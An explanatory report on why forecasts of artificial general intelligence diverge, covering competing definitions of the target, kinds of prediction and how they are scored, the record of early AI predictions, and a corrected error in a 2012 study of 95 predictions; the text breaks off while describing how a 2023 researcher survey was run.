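# Why predictions of artificial general intelligence lack a common method, and what a framework for evaluating AI efforts would need

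## What is being predicted, and what would a shared method be?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The ambition is older than the term, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. As robots continued to struggle with handling objects, Mitchell notes, researchers dropped physical tasks from the definition. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer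 with an internet connection.

People were predicting artificial general intelligence before it had that name. In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that machines would reach a 30% pass rate in his test of conversation by 2000. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) observes that scientists, philosophers and journalists have since predicted such machines at times ranging from very soon to never. Forecasts published between 2024 and 2026 still differ widely, giving the decisive year as 2027, 2047, 2050 or 2116, depending on who answered and exactly what they were asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, remarks that nobody has established methods for making such judgements well.

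Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence differ partly because forecasters disagree about the world and partly because they are predicting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, finds that definitions explain part of the disagreement, but that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often still reach very different conclusions.

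### Forecasts, feasibility claims and progress claims

A timeline forecast attaches a date, or a probability by a date, to a stated milestone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published one called *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

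A feasibility claim is a claim that AGI can or cannot be built, either at all or by a given route. It needs no date. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because of Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic has a true sentence, its Gödel sentence, that the system cannot prove. Lucas held that people can see that this sentence is true and a machine cannot. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his claim is hard to test because he set no limit on what a machine might actually do.

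Progress claims are about the present. They assert that a system or project has come closer to AGI or has reached it. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president Greg Brockman said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Earlier that year, Brockman had put himself "70 to 80% there", as reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, but gave no scale for the percentage. Huang had also declared AGI achieved earlier that year, but he used a very modest working definition, an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

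One kind of statement often serves as evidence for another. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at the company Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Within five days, Lifland and colleagues had used this measured progress claim to forecast a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, had previously given the superhuman researcher even odds of arriving before 2029; after METR's report the whole group forecast 2027. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Readers therefore cannot fully check the observation behind the forecast.

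### The targets called AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Sarma and colleagues note that this leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. OpenAI has not settled either question since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term. Altman, the company's chief executive, had said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

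Survey researchers need a more precise definition, and they usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. Other surveys have used the same initials for weaker thresholds. In an older survey, HLMI meant machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined HLMI for most respondents as machines that collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that threshold while failing at one such task in twenty,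 which would rule out HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it.

Full automation of labour applies the idea of HLMI to occupations. An occupation is automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and the milestone is reached when every occupation is automatable. The two definitions seem to describe nearly the same event, but respondents put full automation almost seventy years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain the gap.

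Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) sets a higher human standard. It is a system that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, introduced the term in 2024, and the AI Futures Project adopted it. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the group's current estimate of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a related numerical definition: a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

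Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 by its consequences rather than by comparison with humans, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built a well-known model around this target in 2020.

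| Target | Human yardstick | Share of work | A forecast attached to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in OpenAI's Charter | "humans", not specified further | "most economically valuable work" | none in the Charter |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | human workers, on quality and cost | every task | Grace and colleagues: 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 2023 survey | human workers, on quality and cost | every occupation | Grace and colleagues: 50% by 2116 |
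| AGI in the 2026 expert panel | 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute: median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| TED-AI | the best professionals | virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project: 35–65% before 2028 |
| Transformative AI | none | none; the test is the size of the economic or social change | Cotra's 2020 model: median around 2050 |

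Forecasters also predict when AI will reach narrower milestones on the way to AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the AI Futures Project's automated coder as an AI capable enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder falls well short of AGI under any of the definitions in the table, though news reports easily conflate the two.

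Some researchers reject the economic framing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, and that equating it with a share of paid work or with high test scores has weakened it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, interviewed by Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, starts from a similar point but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate, but people could ask them almost anything. On his view AGI arrived years ago, so there is nothing left to forecast. A forecaster who agrees with Quattrociocchi and colleagues, however,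 may refuse to count even a machine that does most paid work as AGI.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Definitions also differ in how widely a system must be used, or how large its effects must be, before it counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists when some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when people build that capability into widely used products and ways of working. Social transformation begins when the effects become measurable on a large scale, in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

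Their example is a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045. Suppose a laboratory does have a system in 2030 that can do most economically valuable work. It may be expensive to run at first, regulators may keep it out of medicine and law, and firms would have to reorganise before they could hand work over to it. If all that takes fifteen years, employment statistics will barely move before 2045 and both forecasters will have been right. American manufacturing went through a similar delay, with productivity gains across the sector coming two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

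Both forecasts could be true, but they are not independent. Software spreads faster than electric motors did; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help with its own adoption, as Sarma and colleagues concede. Someone who expects this has reason to think that the economist is wrong if the computer scientist is right. The two then disagree about the length of the gap between stages, and would do so even if they agreed on a definition of AGI.

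Transformative AI belongs to the last stage of this scale by definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale, which puts it between existence and wide deployment. HLMI and full automation of labour sit at the start, or perhaps before it, because Grace and colleagues asked when machines "could be built" to do the work. Sarma and colleagues wrongly describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey's wording expressly excludes. In one passage they also attach the older, weaker wording of HLMI to a result from the newer survey. They disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that people checked it. These errors make the gap between the two survey dates look more natural than it is. Grace and colleagues suggest that some respondents may also have read adoption into a question about feasibility.

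Everyday talk of "timelines" covers an even wider range of events. Thezvi's list of what people may be predicting includes a system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, the moment when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

### Types of prediction and ways of arriving at one

Armstrong and colleagues wanted a scheme that could classify any claim about future AI, so they count every falsifiable statement about it as a prediction. By falsifiable they mean that people who believe the statement expect something different from people who don't. They sort predictions into four types. Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones, as Turing did. Scenarios are conditional claims, such as that large numbers of ordinary workers will lose their jobs if a human-level AI turns out to be cheap to run and easy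 to copy. Plans depend on someone deciding to carry them out, such as a plan to scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer. Issues and metastatements are claims about problems that face some or all approaches, or about the field as a whole. These include Lucas's impossibility argument and the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

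When an argument makes no explicit testable prediction, Armstrong and colleagues try to extract one. They draw from Lucas's argument the claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. This is much weaker than what Lucas claimed, but an engineer could find it to be true or false.

Timeline forecasts correspond to the first of these types, and feasibility claims correspond to plans and issues. The scheme has no place for progress claims, which concern the present. A progress claim becomes a prediction only when its author adds what should follow from it. For example, if GPT-6 Astra is AGI, it should do some work next year that a lesser system could not.

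For ways of arriving at a prediction, Armstrong and colleagues distinguish six:

- A causal model derives the outcome from whatever produces it, as a physicist derives a path from momentum and forces. Different inputs would give a different answer.
- A non-causal model extends a trend without an account of what drives it. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is their standard case.
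- In the outside view, a forecaster puts the case at hand into a class of similar cases and reasons from the class. The economist Robin Hanson grouped a coming AI revolution with earlier leaps in human history, among them farming and industry, and inferred its date and speed from the pattern.
- Philosophical arguments run from flat statements of impossibility to careful accounts of what a builder would have to solve first.
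- Expert judgement bridges the gaps where premises are open to doubt or deductions fall short of rigour.
- Non-expert judgement includes that of eminent people outside their own field. Chief executives, historians and physicists are in general no better than anyone else at predicting AI, in the view of Armstrong and colleagues.

Few predictions use only one method. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, took the outside view by grouping biological evolution, technology and computing into one accelerating process. He then built a causal model on that basis and used Moore's law as an input. His prediction relied mainly on his own expertise.

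Expert judgement is listed as a separate method, but the other methods also rely on it. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people who take the outside view rarely justify their choice of reference class beyond saying that the cases look alike. Forecasters who extrapolate a trend also have to choose the point on it that marks the predicted event, even if the trend itself is measured. For example, the AI Futures Project first based its date for the automated coder on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

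### Resolution, calibration and benchmarks

A resolution criterion is the observable condition that settles whether a forecast came true. Without one, even a bold forecast cannot be graded. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and the October 2026 edition ends its list of nine with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that Benaich does not say there what AGI means. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the year before as two right, five partly right and three wrong. He holds that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, but this rule cannot be applied to "AGI 2027" because the prediction states no conditions.

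The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel of experts a criterion for AGI. Its question resolves positively if, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members agree that a system meeting the definition exists. The question can be settled, but by a vote, so the result still depends on opinion. A published measurement decides a simpler question in the same survey, about the longest time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of 2026.

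Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Assessing calibration takes many settled forecasts, which is a problem for AGI because it can arrive for the first time only once, and no forecaster has a record of predicting such arrivals. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, the combined forecasts have been well calibrated across the questions settled so far. Sarma and colleagues warn that success on short-term questions may not carry over to an event without precedent.

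A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so the system has to work out the goal itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard surrounding software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. The foundation says that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. A benchmark can serve as evidence in a forecast or as part of its resolution criterion, but only after someone has argued that the score represents the ability in question. After reviewing tests proposed since Turing's, the AGI Society concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

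### A working test for a shared method

In this report, AGI forecasters share a method if they agree on what they are predicting, what evidence counts, how to draw a conclusion from that evidence, and how to score the predictions. This is the report's own working test and has no official standing.

Weather forecasting meets all four. The target might be at least one millimetre of rain at a named station between midnight and midnight. For evidence, forecasters everywhere use readings from ground stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites, taken to common standards. To get from evidence to a conclusion, computers solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere many times, from slightly different starting points. If rain falls in seven runs out of ten, forecasters start with a chance of about 70% and correct it for the model's past errors. Scoring needs only the rain gauge and a rule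 for comparing the stated chance with what fell, and after some hundreds of days it shows how good the forecaster is.

Forecasters can share a method without using the same model or reaching the same answer. Weather services, for example, run different models, weigh the same readings differently and still disagree about tomorrow's weather. When two forecasts diverge, agreement on the four parts lets people find the source of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues want something close to this when they ask for a wider range of methods in AGI forecasting and for clarity about whether experts differ over facts, models or values. A shared method would not guarantee accuracy, because forecasters could agree on all four parts and still all be wrong, but the scoring would then reveal their errors.

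Two people who forecast AGI may disagree on any of the four. One may use the OpenAI Charter's definition while the other forecasts HLMI. One may accept METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic while the other rejects it because it relies on redacted data. They may extend the same trend to different points, and they may never have said what would show their forecasts to be wrong. Forecasters could in principle agree on the first three before anyone builds AGI. Scoring is harder because a rain forecast can be checked against a gauge every day, while AGI forecasts don't yet have an outcome that all sides accept. Until they do, scoring has to use nearer events, together with an argument that success in predicting those events is evidence of success in predicting AGI.

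## How were earlier predictions justified, and how did they turn out?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but several older predictions about AI set dates that have since passed. Their record is mixed, although people often cite them as proof that AI researchers have always promised too much. Writers have misquoted some of the best-known predictions, and one much-cited finding about the rest came from a spreadsheet error.

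### Promises from the field's founders

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. Their goal was machines that could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in two months.

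The organisers said little about why a summer would be enough. Armstrong and colleagues infer the organisers' likely reasons from their careers. The organisers were used to turning complicated problems into simple models that produced useful theories or working machines, and intelligence looked like another problem of that sort. Computers already did calculations that had once required very skilled people, so there was no obvious reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. The plan was also careful, breaking intelligence down into separate problems and recognising that searching through every possibility would be inefficient. But the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, and expecting a machine like that to think meant assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

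In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues judged the Dartmouth predictions very wrong and wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than the organisers had thought. The 2014 verdict is slightly harsh, because the proposal promised only a significant advance on one problem and gave no way to recognise such an advance. It is also dated, since computers now use language fluently, though this took more than sixty years.

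Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in a 1958 paper, based on a talk Simon gave in 1957, that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and a computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Simon also said that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, points out that this last claim has no date, though it sounds like a matter of decades. Simon's reasons were that machines could already think, learn and create, and that they were improving rapidly. Many early researchers also believed that working out how to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it could do almost nothing except play chess.

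In his best-known prediction, Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this was a forecast of HLMI, since Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. But a comparative advantage would keep people in work even if machines could do every job, so this expectation doesn't weaken Simon's claim about what machines could technically do. The prediction had not come true by 1980.

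The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful about uncertainty. In 1959 he gave better than even odds that somebody would build "a really useful artificial brain" within a hundred years. If so, he guessed it would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which means roughly 1972 to 1989. The machine would then design a better one, and people would no longer need to work. He later supported the guess with an argument from evolution, though that argument doesn't yield a date. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, but human forms account for only about a million of them. Good concluded that the hard part was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would probably be possible at many times the expense, and one to match the baby Newton would cost only slightly more. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*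 (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites Good's 1962 version of the prediction as an example of one based simply on the predictor's feelings.

Good revised his date more than once. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted events differ a little, but he put them twenty years away in 1959, sixteen in 1962 and twenty-four in 1970.

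Minsky may never have made the prediction about Shakespeare, greasing cars and office politics that writers usually attribute to him. It comes from a 1970 *Life* article in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot named Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

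The denial does not settle what Minsky believed in 1970. He later recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this is from 1981. Minsky did publish a prediction in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. As evidence, he cited machines that learned to play games, did abstract mathematics and handled some ordinary language. If a generation is thirty years, his prediction had failed by 1997.

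### Dreyfus and the puzzle about whom to believe

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked the field in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that decent chess programs were still a long way off. He based his argument partly on the field's short history, in which he saw researchers succeed early, make lofty claims, run into unexpected difficulties and end up disappointed. He expected the difficulties to continue because human language is ambiguous, people rely on context to understand it, and they recognise objects through processes they are not aware of. He thought computers worked too differently to do the same.

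Much of this turned out to be right. In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was expected soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard their original goal was. But Dreyfus also wrote that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, that nobody could yet work directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about "non-digital automata". Digital computers later did most of the things he had thought they couldn't do.

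His reviewers disagree about how much this last error counts against him. Armstrong and colleagues read Dreyfus literally and ignore his later statement that he had never called AI impossible. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus usually used "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed in the style of the 1960s, with explicit symbols and rules, and says other passages in the report make this clear. This reading explains many of Dreyfus's claims of impossibility but fits poorly with his recommendation of non-digital machines, because different programs would have been enough if the programming had been the only problem.

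Armstrong and colleagues find it puzzling that Dreyfus predicted the decade after 1965 more accurately than the Dartmouth group. By the usual standards for choosing between sources, someone in 1965 should have trusted the Dartmouth group. Its members had built computers or done the mathematics behind them, they had learned from experience what machines could and couldn't do, and they had a well-organised plan. Dreyfus was an outsider who ridiculed the experts and relied mainly on his own judgement. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that such standards are only weak evidence of who will be right, and that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have accepted that some of his analysis might be correct.

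Dreyfus's success does not show that outsiders make better predictors. In a 1961 book against AI, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued from Gödel's theorem that machine intelligence was impossible. Muehlhauser found the first four chapters unpersuasive and stopped reading. Taube was as pessimistic as Dreyfus, and anyone who trusted him over the experts would have expected slow progress for bad reasons. Dreyfus had better arguments, and many of his claims about how people think could be tested, which a reader could have noticed without knowing who wrote the report.

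Some experts shared Dreyfus's doubts. Shannon had helped to organise Dartmouth, but in 1961 he said that computers had had only "qualified success" in simulating thought and that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. Two years later he wrote that first-rate translation would require a machine with at least a primitive notion of what the text meant, and that this might take some time and significant innovation. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all. Someone who trusted credentialed experts over outside critics could therefore have reached much the same view as Dreyfus by listening to Shannon.

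### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil made far more checkable predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), with detailed forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He based them on the exponential growth of computing and on his own judgement of how people would use the new machines. Armstrong and colleagues take the computing trends seriously but treat his wider law of accelerating returns as a literary device. They could not find any evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed it.

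To grade the predictions for 2009, they split them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, each of whom worked through the statements in a random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011, since Kurzweil had evidently picked 2009 because it was ten years away. The volunteers made 531 assessments in total:

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
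| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers judged a little over 40% of the predictions true or weakly true. One of them assessed all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the verdicts, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the results. A separate group on another website was harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false, though its members did not assess the predictions in random order.

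Reviewing his own predictions, Kurzweil counted 102 of 108 (94%) as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. He added that even the predictions marked wrong were not all wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues find the volunteers' figure impressive because many of the predictions were specific. For instance, Kurzweil predicted that people would combine idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They trust his model more than his judgement, since someone who grades himself so generously is not learning much from his mistakes. However, the figure can't be compared with other forecasters' results, because nobody asked them in 1999 to predict the same things, and Armstrong and colleagues admit that it is very hard to tell afterwards which predictions were obvious when he made them. The grading is also little evidence about Kurzweil's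 central AGI prediction, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, because someone can be right about the spread of gadgets and wrong about that.

### The study of 95 predictions

Famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember them for being spectacular. To get a better sample, Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 included an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

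The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. Where a source collected several experts' views, he took the median. He did not adjust the dates of predictions for something slightly below human level or well above it, since there were about as many of one as of the other. He had to judge whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or only a deadline. The procedure makes the predictions comparable but discards what the predictors said about their uncertainty. For example, Good allowed that there might be no artificial brain within a hundred years, and a single date omits this.

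The predicted dates varied widely, and predictions fifty years apart were common. Even without the seven dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular explanations. One, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate had chosen a date within five years of their expected death. The other holds that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, close enough to make their work seem important but too far off to embarrass them during their careers. They found some support for this, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead.

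They also divided the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. The 16-to-25-year window contained 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones, and the two groups' graphs of time to AI looked almost identical. They concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and also from 15 older predictions that had already failed.

#### The error

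The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken, apparently because of a misread column. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of 2,778 researchers, had been working with the same database for the research group AI Impacts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), she pointed out that the published data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. It did have a column headed "expert authority", one of eight recording how each person had arrived at a prediction. As far as she could tell, it marked experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Exactly 62 predictions were marked this way. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Sotala suggested that they had misread this column.

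As a result, Kurzweil, Good, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each counted as an expert in one entry and a non-expert in another. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, was listed as a non-expert and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Grace saw only about ten obviously doubtful entries, so the column was somewhat related to expertise. But the comparison was between predictors who gave reasons and predictors who did not, and those groups are too mixed to support conclusions about experts.

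Grace did not have time to classify everyone properly. As a rough substitute she published a grouping by field, and Armstrong calculated how far ahead each group had placed AI:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People working on AGI were about as optimistic as the futurists, while other AI researchers were more cautious. This difference may reflect who chooses to work on AGI more than what they know, since someone who expects AGI in a century has less reason to make it a career. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the percentages for the last group are consistent with a group of only eight people.

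#### What survives

The finding that predictors disagree widely still holds, since it does not depend on who the experts were. The evidence against the Maes-Garreau law also holds. The cluster remains but is weaker. Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last, but this window is 50% wider than the original and contains the same 36% of predictions. For AI researchers the effect is small. If their predictions of less than 75 years had been spread evenly, about 15% would have fallen within the window, and 27% did.

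The resemblance to failed predictions was never strong evidence. Only 15 predictions had failed, and these included almost none of the long-range ones, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had already passed. The study no longer supports the claim that experts do no better than non-experts, though the claim may still be true. Armstrong and Sotala had a separate reason to expect it, since people who predict AGI almost never get feedback they can learn from.

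*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, still repeats the original claim without the correction. So do Sarma and colleagues in RAND's 2026 review, in a passage on why nobody can check how well calibrated AGI forecasters are. They also attribute the cluster to early expert surveys, although it came mostly from statements by individuals, and suggest that the 2023 survey may fit the pattern because its median of 2047 was 24 years away. But they also report that the 2022 survey gave a date of 2060, which was 38 years away and well outside the window.

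### How optimistic early researchers were

The earliest survey Muehlhauser found is better evidence of what researchers in general believed. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computing systems would reach adult human-level intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. The most common answer therefore put human-level AI after 2022, and only about a quarter of respondents made predictions that were clearly wrong by 1992.

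Michie's respondents were much less optimistic than the field's reputation would suggest. Armstrong and colleagues mention his survey as a hint that experts who choose to publish predictions may differ from those who don't. A collection of published predictions would not show this difference, and Armstrong's rule of taking the median expert reduces a survey of 67 people to a single entry. But Michie asked his question after many of the early hopes had faded, so the answers cannot show what the same people would have said in 1960. He apparently did not ask how confident they were either.

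There were sceptics in the earlier period too. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, described the limits of the programs of the day. McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. Minsky said that an existing IBM computer with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Pierce was unmoved and asked whether he would live long enough to see it. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI do not discuss when human-level machines might arrive, and people who expected them soon may have had more reason to write about the timing.

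He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' knowledge to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. By then senior researchers were warning against exaggeration, and in 1984, while business was still booming, some introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. The database contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Claims that the field has promised AGI every decade since the 1950s therefore go well beyond the evidence.

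Muehlhauser asked whether forecasters today should push their dates back to correct for past optimism, and he advises against drawing strong conclusions from the collected predictions. In a cleaned-up version of the database with 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the database worked for MIRI, which had close ties to the futurists and had created the website that carried most of the interviews. A search starting from machine-learning researchers might have found quite different predictions, so the cluster at around twenty years may partly reflect the habits of one social circle.

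Muehlhauser also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the hopes of optimists such as Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously attempted a forecast, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He cannot really test this, because he read Dreyfus knowing what had happened in the next fifty years. But the arguments for caution were available in the 1960s to anyone who looked for them, which makes the early failures weaker evidence that AI is unpredictable in principle. There is very little evidence of what most researchers expected in the following decades, since Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on the question until 2005.

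## What do expert surveys and forecasting platforms rest on?

A survey puts the same question to everyone in a defined group, including researchers who would never have published a predicted date. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, has run four surveys since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions a standing panel, and Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up. All three collect personal judgements, and the dates they report depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

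### How a survey turns answers into a date

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They emailed the 18,459 people with working addresses, describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and offering $50 for taking part. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded.

The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. It asked the other half for the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person therefore supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability.

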